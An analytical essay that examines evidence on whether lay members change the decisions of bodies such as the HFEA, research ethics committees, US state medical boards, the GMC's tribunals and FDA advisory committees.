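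The HFEA's ordinary board meetings are open to the public, and it puts recordings of them online. Researchers could learn more about what lay members contribute from these recordings than from the minutes. They could note who raised each objection and whether the text changed afterwards. It would be harder to isolate the effect of the lay *majority*, because the HFEA has always had one and there is no second UK fertility regulator run by professionals to compare it with.

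### Too little science, or the wrong lay members?

The most thorough criticism of the HFEA's membership came in a 2005 report from the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. According to Progress Educational Trust's *UK committee split over reproductive technology report*, only five of the committee's ten MPs endorsed the report. The dissenters called it "light on ethics" and too dismissive of public opinion.

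In one of the report's two criticisms of the HFEA's membership, the committee shared what it called widespread concerns about members' scientific and clinical expertise. It still defended the lay majority because it thought the final say on issues of public concern should lie outside the scientific and medical communities. In its *Government Response to the Report from the House of Commons*, the UK Government agreed about the lay majority and replied that the HFEA could always consult experts or co-opt them onto its committees. But *Human Reproductive Technologies and the Law*, a text in the political archive of the former MP Brooks Newmark, called the lack of a sound scientific basis "indefensible" even if lay members remained in charge.

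Today's HFEA is less open to this complaint. Its scientific committee includes non-voting experts, professionals chair two of its committees, and in January 2026 its board had as many professionals as the Act allows. The lay members who seem best able to follow the science, such as Watson, also help. But giving a lay seat to a retired biologist leaves one fewer for people with no background in research.

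The committee also complained that all the members, lay and professional, came from one side of the moral argument. It sympathised with the view that people opposed in principle to assisted reproduction had been "unreasonably excluded". But it thought that simply adding them would change the nature of the organisation, and that the government should first review the whole system of regulation and advice.

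The government replied that nothing barred opponents from joining, but that Parliament had decided some embryo research and treatment should be lawful, and a member who refused every licence on principle would frustrate that decision. This is a good answer for licensing, because an applicant is entitled to a hearing from people who might say yes. It is less convincing for the board's policy work. Someone who thinks embryos deserve much more protection could have contributed usefully to the debate on additional testing, where the law left choices open and nobody was asking for a licence.

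The MPs thought that this narrow selection had already affected the HFEA's behaviour. They wrote that the members supported assisted reproduction and so unsurprisingly wanted more of it, and that the HFEA had gone beyond its legal role by promoting egg and sperm donation in its publications. The government denied this, saying that members had acted impartially and that the law required the HFEA to give donors information. One disputed set of publications is weak evidence of bias, but the MPs' general point holds. A lay majority protects against control by a profession but doesn't ensure that members disagree about the values at stake.

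Opponents of embryo research have also pointed to the HFEA's record. One wrote in a 2010 commentary, published by the Progress Educational Trust, that the HFEA had never "ultimately" refused a research licence, and found this hard to reconcile with strict control. The health secretary attributed this to the HFEA working closely with research teams as they developed their projects, which gave the writer another reason to doubt its independence.

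A record without refusals could mean that the regulator is too friendly, that weak applicants drop out, or that they improve their plans until the committee can accept them. The Licence Committee's meeting on 7 May 2026 fits the last explanation at least in part. The committee approved all six research items on its agenda, including two it had previously deferred to ask for more information. It gave the two new projects one-year licences and the three renewals three-year licences. James told the board that members read the papers in detail, and he spoke about the number of eggs and embryos that some projects needed.

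To find out whether the committee restrains researchers, someone would have to compare what they first asked for with what the committee approved, including the number of embryos and the conditions. Even if the committee is strict, that wouldn't show that its lay members are responsible.

The MPs had more success on openness. They called it unacceptable for the HFEA to withhold information about licence applications without a legal basis. The government replied that the HFEA now put inspection records and Licence Committee minutes online. Outsiders can therefore check the committee's reasoning, but not how individual members voted.

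### Attempts to change the law

In 2005 the government planned to replace the HFEA and the Human Tissue Authority with a single regulator, but the merger never happened. According to a later UK Government paper, the government was already reviewing the 1990 Act, which it considered still fit for purpose but in need of updating. The government's proposals that came out of the review kept licensing by an independent body.

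The HFEA has since recommended its own changes to the Act in *Modernising fertility law* (2023), arguing that the fertility sector, popular attitudes and the science had all changed greatly in 33 years. The government did not include these changes in the 2026 King's Speech, which lists the laws that ministers plan to introduce. Julia Chain, who chairs the HFEA, told the board in May that this was disappointing. The chief executive told members that the speech did include a bill to create a single patient record for the NHS, and the Regulating for Growth Bill, parts of which might help regulators in general.

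The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent research body, was also preparing a report, which the HFEA expected in autumn 2026, on whether scientists should be allowed to study embryos beyond 14 days. The HFEA can advise ministers on that question, but only Parliament can change the 14-day limit.

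## What do lay members contribute to research ethics committees?

The HFEA's minutes rarely show what a lay member added to a discussion. There is better evidence on research ethics committees, which can approve a study, ask for changes or turn it down. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed their members and, in the United States, recorded their meetings.

### How many lay members do the rules require?

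Research ethics committees in England used to reserve a third of their seats for lay members. Hapeshi's *Recruiting ethical expertise*, a Cardiff University thesis on these committees, sets out the rules as they stood in 2014. A committee could have up to 18 members, so a full one needed six lay members. Half of the lay members had to be "lay plus", meaning that they had no background in healthcare or health research. The others could include a nurse who had retired five years earlier.

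The legal minimum is now much lower for committees that review drug trials. Since 28 April 2026, under *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, such a committee has needed only five members, including a chair, who together can judge the science, the medicine and the ethics. It can give an opinion on a trial only at a meeting attended by at least five members, one of them lay. Before the change, seven had to attend. Scottish committees that review trials on adults who cannot consent keep their own rules.

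| Rules | Size of committee | Minimum number of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| England in 2014 | Up to 18 | One third lay, and half of those "lay plus" |
| UK committees for drug trials since 28 April 2026 | At least 5 | One lay member present at each full meeting |
| United States | At least 5 | One non-scientist and one unaffiliated member, who may be the same person |
| Canada around 2010 | At least 5 | One community representative |

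The new attendance rule requires a lay member to be present, whereas professionals at the HFEA could in theory hold a valid board meeting on their own. If an ethics committee's only lay member is ill, the committee can't give an opinion on a drug trial that day. But the regulations would allow a committee of 18 to have a single lay member.

The Health Research Authority's stated reason for the new minimum is that it keeps UK committees in line with Good Clinical Practice, an international standard for drug trials. The Authority expects no loss of quality in the committees' reviews. The government also wanted to remove detailed lists of professional roles from the law because such lists go out of date.

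Countries can require more lay members than an international minimum, and several have. Hemminki (2016), in *Research ethics committees in the regulation of clinical research*, compared four countries around 2010. England then required a third of members to be lay and Finland required at least two lay members, although the same European directive governed drug trials in both. New Zealand has set its minimum as high as half.

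Lay membership is well above the legal minimum so far. Westmore counted more than 280 lay members among just over 900 in April 2026, or about 31 per cent, and lay members held around a third of chair and vice-chair posts. The Health Research Authority appoints members to 64 committees in England, according to its *Managing REC members recruitment and appointment policy*. That works out at about 14 members per committee, four or five of them lay. Westmore describes them as people with no professional background in research, healthcare or social care, which would rule out the retired nurse. By that definition, today's committees may have more real outsiders than the old rule required.

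The law no longer requires those extra seats. The authority still plans for seven people at each meeting and promises to monitor membership, but it could let lay numbers fall far without breaking the rules, and it might be tempted to if volunteers became scarce. Total membership has already fallen by about a quarter since 2014, when England had more than 1,200 members on 69 committees.

### What researchers heard in meetings

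The most detailed study of outside members at work comes from the United States. Lidz, Simon and colleagues observed and taped 17 meetings at large medical research centres for *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012). They coded the transcripts to compare unaffiliated members, whom they called "community members", with everyone else. They also interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff.

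These boards assign each application to reviewers, who are supposed to know it better than the rest of the board. Community members were seldom the primary reviewer and told the researchers they felt hesitant about the role. As second or third reviewers, they participated less than other members in the same position. When they reviewed an application, they were more likely than other reviewers to focus on confidentiality.

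Community members played a much greater part in discussing applications that the board had assigned to someone else. In those discussions, they concentrated on what researchers would tell volunteers before asking for their consent. This may be because reviewing is intimidating. A reviewer has to assess the whole study, including the pharmacology, while other members can limit their comments to what they are sure about. Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members offered a non-scientific view of the study and its consent form more than they represented the community.

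*The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012), by much the same team, examined how often people other than the chair and assigned reviewers speak. It used data from meetings at eight of the 25 US medical centres with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health. Chairs and primary reviewers contributed a lot, and other members contributed little. The two papers are compatible if community members speak more than other unassigned members but still far less than the chair.

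Anyone who wants lay members to influence a discussion should therefore look at which jobs they get. Community members on these US boards were rarely primary reviewers, a job that involves a lot of talking. In England, lay people hold about a third of the chair and vice-chair posts, so many of them should have more say than their numbers suggest. The American recordings can't confirm this, because English meetings run differently. Hemminki found, for example, that researchers normally attended English meetings to answer questions, so lay members could ask them about anything they didn't understand.

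Candilis and colleagues argued that if most members say little, smaller boards might work equally well. US rules require at least five members, while some surveys put the average at 15 or more. But speaking time is a poor measure of a member's value, because a member who says nothing can still vote, and one question about a dangerous procedure may be more useful than a long summary.

A smaller board could give lay members more voting power or isolate them. A single non-scientist has a fifth of the votes on a board of five, compared with less than 7 per cent on a board of 15. But the only non-scientist on a board of five has no lay colleague to back an unpopular objection.

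Both studies looked at leading research hospitals, so they are a weak guide to what happens at a small college. The label "community member" can also include people with long scientific careers. Butcher (2020), in *Community Member's Perspective*, describes joining the board of Ochsner, a health system in Louisiana, to represent the public. He had been a research scientist for more than 50 years, had served on such boards as a scientist for 25 of them, and had once been based at Ochsner. He volunteered after talking to his doctor, who headed the board at the time. Butcher can surely spot problems that a shopkeeper would miss, but he is not lay in the ordinary sense. If some of the community members on the tapes had similar careers, a real outsider may say less about the science than the recordings suggest.

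### What members say about themselves

Most other evidence comes from asking people. Sengupta and Lo (2003) surveyed 32 non-scientist and unaffiliated members of 11 US boards, the group whose long service and advanced degrees came up earlier. According to Klitzman, 28 of them (88 per cent) had occasionally felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists on their board, and 25 (78 per cent) wanted more education for the role.

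Lay members wanted more education when they joined and continuing training afterwards, according to Relias Media's *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect*. Sengupta told the publication that a board's culture would change only if scientists changed how they responded to lay members. That would be harder to arrange than training, particularly since the chair is usually a scientist too.

The 88 per cent figure may overstate the problem, since most of these people had served for years and a single rude remark in that time could be enough for a yes. But the survey reached people who had stayed, and those who felt worst may have left.

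People can also feel out of place even when nobody has been rude. Klitzman spoke to a longtime board administrator with no scientific training who said, "sometimes I think my questions are stupid". She didn't think her colleagues looked down on her, but she felt apart from them in a room full of white men in white coats. An assumption that everyone else shares is most likely to go unquestioned in a room like that. If lay members are there to ask outsiders' questions, embarrassment stops them from doing their job.

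What members say they care about doesn't always match what researchers hear them discuss. Klitzman describes a study by Rothstein and Phuong in which unaffiliated members were less likely than doctors and nurses to list confidentiality and privacy as very important to them personally. Yet Lidz and colleagues found that community members were more likely than other reviewers to concentrate on confidentiality. The studies used different samples, which may explain the conflict. Lay members may also raise confidentiality often, without caring about it most, because it is a comfortable subject for someone who fears getting the science wrong.

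There is a similar gap over whether lay members represent the community. Allison, Abbott and Wichman (2008), in *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*, surveyed boards that review the National Institutes of Health's own research. About 25 non-scientists and 84 scientists responded. Two-thirds of the non-scientists and more than three-quarters of the scientists agreed that the non-scientists represented community views. On the tapes, however, community members did little that looked like representation. Anderson interviewed 16 members who were both unaffiliated and non-scientists, and they were unclear about whom they represented.

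The way a body describes a seat may affect how its holder behaves. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that compared non-scientists on ethics committees with members of community advisory boards, which are separate groups that advise researchers. The non-scientists thought of themselves as lacking expertise, while the advisory board members thought of themselves as experts on their own community and experience. The title "non-scientist" is discouraging because it describes members by what they don't know, though the two roles may have attracted different people in the first place.

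### Who is the expert?

Scientists and doctors tend to dominate committee discussions, according to several of the studies that Tumilty and colleagues collected. Two British theses explain the relationship between experts and lay members very differently.

For *The Work of Phase I Ethics Committees*, Humphreys (2012) interviewed 20 lay and expert members of independent committees that reviewed the first trials of new drugs on healthy volunteers. He chose these committees because they handled only one kind of study, which he expected to make members' roles unusually clear. But several members did not know whether they, or some of their colleagues, were lay or expert.

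Despite that confusion, members still gave experts a privileged position, and they thought of an expert as a doctor or someone closely tied to medicine. Their reviews put safety ahead of insurance for injured volunteers, the readability of the consent form and the fairness of the rules on who could take part. In doing so, they knowingly duplicated the work of a separate expert body, which was legally responsible for checking each trial's science and safety and had to agree before any trial could start.

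Humphreys blames the dominance of the medical profession. If medical knowledge is the only kind that counts, a committee has little reason to train its lay members or define their role. His account fits the American complaints about respect. However, he was himself a lay member of one of these committees, which gave him access that few researchers get, and his puzzlement at its workings when he joined may also have shaped his theory. A committee also has good reason to be preoccupied with safety when it is about to let someone take a drug no human has ever taken. By 2013 the health service's system had absorbed England's few private committees, so his findings describe a type of committee that no longer exists in that form.

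Unlike Humphreys, who saw dominance, Hapeshi saw teamwork. She asked members of health service committees in south-west England to sort statements about lay members on a grid, then looked for people who had sorted them in similar ways. This technique, called Q methodology, finds shared points of view but can't show how common each one is in the wider population. She then conducted ten interviews.

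People held six views of the lay role. Some saw lay members mainly as part of a team. Others thought they were there for their skills and did not represent anyone, while a third group saw them as the voice of ordinary people. A fourth group saw no difference between the jobs of lay and expert members. A fifth saw lay members in a traditional role, and a sixth saw them as a complement to the experts. Recruiters with different views of the role could easily disagree about which candidates to accept.

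Hapeshi proposed classing members as specialists or generalists instead of "lay" or "expert". Specialists would bring the knowledge that the law then required, such as statistics or pharmacy. Generalists would bring whatever else the committee needed, such as nursing, law or computing. All members would train in ethics and regulation. When a lawyer left, the committee would advertise for another lawyer. Hapeshi drew on work on types of expertise by Collins and Evans, who both supervised or advised on her thesis.

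The proposal is practical, and it would give nervous newcomers a better title than "non-scientist". But it would remove the protection that lay seats are supposed to provide. Hapeshi's generalists include nurses and other clinicians, so a committee could fill every generalist seat from within healthcare. In her thesis, she assumes that the committees already protect patients adequately and does not set out to test that. Someone who worries that professionals are too lenient with one another would want a rule that excludes some of them, even if the committee works well together.

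The two theses may each be right about different committees. They may also describe the same behaviour, because when everyone defers to the doctors, even the people deferring can feel that they are part of a good team.

### Do lay members only correct consent forms?

A consent form tells volunteers what a study involves and what could go wrong. A common complaint is that lay members spend their time making small changes to the form's wording while the experts decide everything else.

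Plenty of evidence supports a milder version of this. In the survey by Allison and colleagues, nearly three-quarters of the non-scientists named the consent form as their primary duty. Tumilty and colleagues report that most lay members focus on it and rely heavily on scientists' opinions about the rest of the study. Bruce Gordon, a professor of paediatrics who chaired a board in Nebraska, argues in *Nurture input from community members* that these members get "shunted into things they're going to be 'good' at". A chair who does this probably means to be kind, but the member then has few chances to become good at anything else.

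"Only" is wrong, because the recordings show community members taking up confidentiality as well. The size of their job also depends on the board's habits. One person told Klitzman that their board generally avoids making a doctor or scientist the primary reviewer, so the task sometimes falls to a community member. Other boards ask community members to read just the consent form.

Whole boards have also long concentrated on consent forms. In an early US study described by the National Academies, boards changed or requested more information about half of all projects, and the largest share of the changes concerned consent forms and procedures. If lay members pay too much attention to paperwork, they share that habit with their colleagues or learned it from them.

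One chair told Klitzman that the board gives extra weight to community members' opinions when it decides whether to postpone a study or ask for small revisions. A study has to wait if its consent form isn't clear, so a lay member of that board can delay a trial by saying that a paragraph makes no sense. The same chair admitted that doctors struggle to read a form as someone with a sixth-grade education would, because they know all the words.

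That is a good reason to want another reader, but many lay members may be unsuitable. Most of the people Sengupta and Lo surveyed had advanced degrees and years of practice at reading consent forms. One of the community members the chair praised was a law professor. His campaign for clear wording was useful, but he can't read a form the way someone with little schooling would. It would be better to give the form to a dozen people like the intended volunteers and ask them what they think they are agreeing to. A committee that did this routinely would need its lay members less for proofreading, so they could spend the time on whether the study is fair, or whether anyone should be asked to take the risk at all.

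Better forms also have a limited effect on safety. A clear form can describe a badly designed trial, and volunteers may sign it because they trust the hospital. One person quoted in *Do IRB meetings follow the Common Rule*, a trade-press report on US boards, doubted that an 18-page consent form protects anybody. Lidz, interviewed for the same report, said some boards used checklists about vulnerable groups but never discussed why a study had left certain groups out. If a study leaves out children, for example, nobody learns whether the drug works the same way for them. A non-scientist could easily have asked about these exclusions.

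### Why no study shows that lay members make research safer

The review by Tumilty and colleagues is the best guide to how much researchers know. In February 2022 they searched databases and seven journals for English-language studies of who sits on ethics committees and what expertise those members have. They found 38 studies, including 16 from the United States and three from the United Kingdom. Nineteen of the 38 were surveys, 13 were interview studies, five were case studies that combined surveys, interviews and documents, and one used a writing exercise.

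Nearly all of this evidence is about what people say, and none of the listed methods involved sitting in a meeting and noting who spoke. The review is incomplete, since it does not cite the recordings analysed by Lidz and Candilis or Sengupta and Lo's survey. Adding them wouldn't change its main conclusion that few studies examine committee membership or how it affects decisions. The review found no studies on including the perspectives of people who had taken part in research.

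One finding in the review suggests that outsiders judge risk differently. Healthy people rated typical research risks higher than they would be rated under federal regulations. Those people were not committee members, however, and nobody knows whether they would have kept their view on a committee with a cardiologist. Higher estimates are also not necessarily better. A committee that overrates risk may delay a trial of a drug that would have saved lives, and its records would not show those deaths.

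Showing that lay members make research safer would require a measure of safety that reflects the committee's work, and there is no accepted measure. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, called for measures of the quality and effectiveness of ethics review. Counting injured volunteers would be a crude substitute, because serious injuries are uncommon in most kinds of research, and drug regulators, the companies paying for trials and the doctors running them also try to prevent them. The count would also miss any injuries a committee prevented by stopping a dangerous study.

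Finding a fair comparison is just as hard. All four countries that Hemminki compared require at least one lay or non-scientist member, so there is no obvious group of committees without any. England, where about a third of members are lay, and the United States, where one may be enough, also differ in who appoints the members, whether researchers attend and how closely anyone checks the committees' work. Any of these could explain a difference in injuries between the two countries.

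Researchers could answer narrower questions more easily. They could give the same made-up application, with several dangers planted in it, to mock panels with different numbers of lay members and count how many dangers each panel found. They could also test whether volunteers understand a real study better after lay members have worked on its consent form. Neither experiment would prove that research had become safer, but both would measure something closer to safety than members' opinions of their own usefulness.

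The 2026 rules may provide a more natural comparison. If some UK committees let lay membership fall towards the minimum and others keep a third, researchers could follow both groups and see whether their questions to applicants diverge. They would have to start soon to record what the committees asked before the numbers changed. They could compare one lay member with five, but for drug trials they couldn't compare one with none, because a committee can't lawfully give its opinion without a lay member present.

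## Do lay members change what medical regulators decide?

Researchers can compare US medical boards that have lay members with boards that have none, which they cannot do with UK drug-trial committees. The boards are state bodies that license doctors and discipline them for misconduct, and nearly all have a majority of doctors. In 1993, six boards had no public members, as lay members are called in the US, while on one board public members held more than 40 per cent of the seats. If doctors are lenient with other doctors and public members prevent this, boards with more public members should discipline doctors more often.

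### Comparing each board with itself

Law and Hansen (2009), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, tested that prediction on 65 boards. Some states have two because they license osteopathic physicians separately. Their data covered each board's membership and how often it disciplined doctors in 1993, 1996, 1999 and 2003. The boards averaged about seven disciplinary actions a year for every 1,000 licensed doctors, from reprimands to the loss of a licence.

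Law and Hansen looked at changes within each board, because comparing strict states with lenient ones would have been misleading. A state whose politicians distrust doctors might appoint more public members and also discipline more doctors, without one causing the other. If a board's share of public members rose from 10 to 20 per cent between 1996 and 1999, for example, they asked whether its disciplinary rate then rose by more than the rate at boards whose share had stayed the same.

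In simplified form, their model is:

discipline rate = effect of board characteristics + effect of state conditions + board effect + year effect + error

The board effect accounts for anything about a board that stays the same throughout, such as a tradition of strictness, and the year effect for anything that affects every board at once. State conditions include income, government spending and the governor's party.

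The paper gives a coefficient of 4.96 for public members, with a standard error of 5.56. That is the estimated effect of going from no public members to only public members. No board made that change, so the table divides both figures by ten to show the effect of a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of public members. Each range extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

| Change at the board | Estimated change in yearly actions per 1,000 doctors | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
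|---|---|---|---|
| Public members' share rises by 10 percentage points | +0.50 | 0.56 | −0.59 to +1.59 |
| Board becomes independent of state government | +1.66 | 0.90 | −0.10 to +3.42 |
| One more full-time staff member per 1,000 doctors | +0.28 | 0.16 | −0.03 to +0.59 |
| One more board member per 1,000 doctors | +1.14 | 0.36 | +0.43 to +1.85 |

Law and Hansen concluded that independence and resources increase discipline and that public members make no difference. They counted a board as independent if it could decide disciplinary cases without consulting other parts of the state government. The evidence for independence and staffing is weaker than this suggests, because their effects are statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a loose standard. The effect of board size meets a strict standard, but a board that licenses 20,000 doctors would need 20 extra members to achieve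 the change in the table.

### Why this doesn't prove that public members have no effect

The best estimate is that raising the share of public members by ten percentage points would increase discipline by about 7 per cent, but the range runs from an 8 per cent decrease to a 22 per cent increase. Law and Hansen's data therefore can't rule out an effect nearly as large as the 23.5 per cent increase they find for independence, which they call economically significant.

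*Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* concludes that board composition and funding "do not affect" discipline, which overstates the result. Gorman (2009), a short summary with the same title, reports only that the study found no evidence of an effect.

The estimate is imprecise partly because the share of public members varied little. At most boards, they held between 10 and 30 per cent of the seats throughout the period. No board had a public majority, so the study can't show what effect a lay majority like the HFEA's would have.

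Law and Hansen acknowledge that if boards decided by simple majority, the data would vary too little to show whether public members matter. They understood that boards usually needed near-unanimity, which could give even a small minority influence. But that influence may only work against punishment. If nearly everyone must agree before the board can punish a doctor, two members can block a punishment but can't impose one. Such a rule could help doctors who wanted leniency much more than public members who wanted stricter discipline.

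The number of disciplinary actions is also a crude measure of what public members do. It stays the same when a member protects patients by persuading the board to pursue a dangerous surgeon instead of a doctor with untidy paperwork, and it falls when a member spots a weak case against an innocent doctor.

An earlier study by Dolan and Urban, using data from 1960 to 1977, did find that boards disciplined doctors more often when people from outside medicine participated more. Law and Hansen suggest that the results differ because outside scrutiny had increased. In the mid-1960s boards disciplined about 0.06 per cent of doctors a year, and few people outside the profession paid attention. By the 1990s insurers, consumer groups and the press were watching doctors, so boards had reason to be stricter whoever sat on them. If they are right, lay members make the most difference where a regulator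 gets little other outside scrutiny.

The difference may also come from the methods. Dolan and Urban did not compare each board with itself over time, so their result may reflect states that were strict for other reasons. Law and Hansen say they also found a significant link for lesser penalties, such as reprimands, when they left out the board effects, but neither of the relevant estimates in their table is significant even at the 10 per cent level. The estimates are 1.72 and 1.87, with standard errors of 1.14 and 1.22.

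### Tracing a contrary claim

*What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* (2024) lists adequate budgets and staff, independence from government and non-physician board members among the features associated with higher rates of severe discipline. The finding about non-physician members seems to contradict Law and Hansen.

The footnote to that sentence, "*Id.*", cites the same three works as the previous footnote. One is a study by DuBois and colleagues of 280 cases of serious wrongdoing by doctors between 2008 and 2016. Such cases can reveal a lot about how doctors offend and how long they get away with it, but a collection of offenders is a poor way to compare boards that have many public members with boards that have few.

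The other two works are rankings from Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for stricter discipline. In *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2009-2011*, Wolfe, Williams and Zaslow (2012) list eight conditions that they think help a board do better, including funding, staffing, leadership and independence from state medical societies. They don't include public members in the list, and they don't test any of the eight conditions. Public Citizen's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2017-2019* compares how many serious actions each board took per 1,000 doctors. This kind of ranking shows which boards are stricter but doesn't explain why.

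This is weak support for the claim, but the claim may still be true, and it needn't conflict with Law and Hansen's result. Boards with more public members could be stricter on average because the same politics leads to both more public members and stricter decisions, even if adding a public member to a particular board changes nothing. The word "severe" doesn't explain the difference either, because Law and Hansen also analysed lic
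ences removed and again found a small positive estimate with a much larger margin of error.

Public Citizen has since supported having public members on medical boards. Wolfe and Oshel (2023), in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2019-2021*, want governors to appoint a substantial number who are free of conflicts of interest and committed to protecting the public. Oshel and Steinbrook repeat the recommendation in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*. The proposal is reasonable, but neither report bases it on a comparison of boards with more and fewer public members.

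The rankings show wide differences between state boards. From 2021 to 2023 Ohio took 1.82 serious actions a year per 1,000 doctors, almost 11 times the rate in neighbouring Indiana. Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to think Ohio's doctors are 11 times worse. Rates can also change quickly at a single board. Pennsylvania's main medical board took 30 serious actions in 2021, 13 in 2022 and none in 2023. With swings that large, the effect of one or two extra public members would be easy to miss.

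A researcher could match these rates to the number of public members on each board over several years. That would update Law and Hansen's test, which uses data more than 20 years old.

### Is a quarter of the seats enough?

The Federation of State Medical Boards recommends that public members make up 25 per cent of a board. *Consumer background and composition on state medical boards* (Wojcieszak, 2021) found that nearly half of boards had reached that level among their voting members.

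The federation's target of 25 per cent is modest, since the average share of public members in Law and Hansen's data was already 22 per cent. Their estimate implies that going from 22 to 25 per cent would add about 0.15 actions per 1,000 doctors a year, a 2 per cent rise that is too small to notice. On a board of 12, the target gives public members three seats. They could support one another, unlike a lone outsider, but the nine doctors could still outvote them. The 2024 paper on state boards argues for a "critical mass" of public members but does not show that a quarter is enough.

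Wojcieszak also found that more than half of public members had no measurable medical experience or background, including in patient safety. He treats this as a possible weakness, but someone who wants outsiders on the board could equally see it as evidence that the seats are going to the right people. Expertise in patient safety might be a good compromise, because a person can know how hospitals fail without being a doctor or owing anything to doctors. If every public member needed it, though, the seats would go to people who already work around medicine.

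*Doctors Playing Lawyers*, by Allensworth and Gallagher, argues that the doctors lack expertise too, because the busy volunteers who decide these cases have too little training in regulation and too few written standards to follow. It describes a 2019 Tennessee hearing about a doctor who had federal convictions for drug trafficking and healthcare fraud and had sold prescriptions for cash. The panel member who led the discussion, also a doctor, was on his second day in the job and had received two hours of orientation. He thought the convicted doctor had "a good heart", and the panel gave the convicted doctor his licence back.

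Public records in North Carolina showed that the man had faced an earlier complaint about an inappropriate relationship with a 16-year-old patient. Nobody gave the panel those records. A public member might have been less forgiving, but would have had the same incomplete file and lack of guidance.

Most complaints never reach a hearing. Only about 2 per cent of complaints against US doctors lead to public discipline, and someone from the profession usually advises on whether a complaint is worth investigating. A public member who votes only at hearings therefore has no say over most of the cases that a lenient profession might want to drop. The 2024 paper recommends putting public members on the committees that screen complaints, and requiring one of these committees to review any complaint of possible sexual misconduct before it can be dismissed. This might do more than adding another public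 member to the full board, but counting members would not reveal its effect, because the board's make-up would stay the same.

### Shipman and the General Medical Council

The UK went further in adding lay members than any of the US boards that Law and Hansen studied. The General Medical Council (GMC), which registers the country's doctors and sets their standards, began in 1858 as a body run by doctors for doctors. Doctors elected most of the council's members until the 2000s. A reform in 2003 cut the council from 104 members to 35, of whom 14 were lay. In 2009 it became a council of 12 lay and 12 medical members, all appointed, and in 2013 it shrank to six of each.

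People often attribute these changes to the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered hundreds of his patients. The GMC struck him off only after a court convicted him of 15 murders in 2000. The Shipman Inquiry, led by the judge Janet Smith, then investigated how he had escaped detection for so long. Smith concluded that the GMC put fair treatment of the doctor ahead of protecting patients wherever its disciplinary procedures left room for discretion. She wanted explicit standards for every stage of a case and an independent body to decide the outcome.

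Her report on the GMC came out in December 2004, after the first big increase in the share of lay members, so it can't have caused that increase. It did help to end the medical majority. Other scandals had already damaged the GMC's reputation, including incompetent surgery and doctors who sexually assaulted patients, and ministers were under pressure from bereaved families and the press. In 2007 the government proposed that lay members should have at least as many seats as professionals on the councils of health regulators, partly so that nobody would think professional concerns dominated.

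With equal numbers of lay members and doctors, neither group can pass a change unless someone from the other group votes with it or is absent. On a US board with a medical majority, the doctors can pass a change without any lay votes.

Since 2012, the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service, not the council, has decided whether a particular doctor keeps practising. The GMC funds the service, which makes its decisions separately. A panel of three, including at least one lay person, hears each case, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. The chair is usually a lawyer, and a lawyer who isn't a doctor counts as lay, so a typical panel has two lay members and one doctor.

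In 2021 the government proposed replacing the councils of health regulators with boards on which senior staff would sit beside outside appointees. In December 2024 the GMC began regulating physician associates and anaesthesia associates, who work alongside doctors, under a new legal framework, and ministers intended to update the law on doctors along similar lines. A rule requiring equal numbers of lay and medical members would be harder to apply to a board that includes staff. A chief executive who has never practised medicine is lay by most definitions, but she depends on the regulator for her salary.

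### Does the British system punish doctors more?

Allensworth and Gallagher compared five years of decisions by the Tennessee medical board with two years of decisions by UK tribunals. They called a penalty severe if it stopped the doctor from practising, even temporarily. Penalties were severe in 56 per cent of the 264 Tennessee cases and 88 per cent of the 218 UK cases. For sexual misconduct, the figures were 67 and 95 per cent.

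Much of the gap could come from the way cases reach a decision, although it is large and fits the idea that panels with fewer doctors are stricter. In the UK, two GMC case examiners, at most one of them a doctor, close weak cases, resolve minor ones with a warning or an agreement, and send only serious ones to a tribunal. The Tennessee figures, by contrast, include settlements that doctors negotiated with the board's lawyers. The tribunals' figures would therefore look harsher even if both systems treated identical doctors the same way.

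The UK tribunals differ from the Tennessee board in almost every other way that might matter. Their members get several days of training and regular updates. They follow detailed published guidance, which recommends striking a doctor off for certain kinds of misconduct. Another public body can appeal if it thinks a penalty is too light. Allensworth and Gallagher favour the whole system, including the stronger lay presence, but their data can't separate the effect of one part from that of another.

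Comparing the GMC's decisions before and after it got equal numbers of lay and medical members wouldn't help much either. In 2008, shortly before that change, it lowered the standard of proof in disciplinary cases from the criminal standard to the balance of probabilities, which alone should have led to more findings against doctors.

A better comparison is possible within the UK system, because the mix of members varies between tribunals. Over several years, six panels heard the case of one doctor in Scotland, whom a tribunal eventually struck off. Three panels had two lay members and one doctor, and the other three had two doctors and one lay member. All six worked under the same law and had the same kind of training.

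The tribunals publish their decisions, so it would be tedious but not difficult to collect a few hundred and see whether panels with a lay majority suspend or strike off doctors more often than panels with a medical majority. Researchers would have to check how the service assigns members, because it might put more doctors on cases that depend on clinical skill. If it assigns them mostly by availability, this would be a much fairer test than comparing decisions in London with decisions in Nashville.

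### Consumers and patients at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives lay people a different role. It asks committees of outside experts for advice on new drugs, vaccines and medical devices, and many of these committees include a consumer representative, a patient representative or both. Some people want to copy this arrangement for AI.

Consumer representatives speak for the public in general and usually have links to a consumer or community organisation. They must be able to analyse scientific data, so many are scientists or health professionals. Patient representatives have had the disease in question or cared for someone with it, which makes them lived-experience members.

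Patient and consumer representatives on drug advisory committees have usually had a vote on questions such as whether a drug works. On device panels they take part in the discussion but don't vote, and for consumer representatives the statute sets that restriction.

Even a voting representative has little power over the result. On a committee of 11, one vote is decisive only if the other ten split evenly, and the FDA does not have to follow the committee's vote. In November 2020 a committee considered whether the main trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, could count as primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June.

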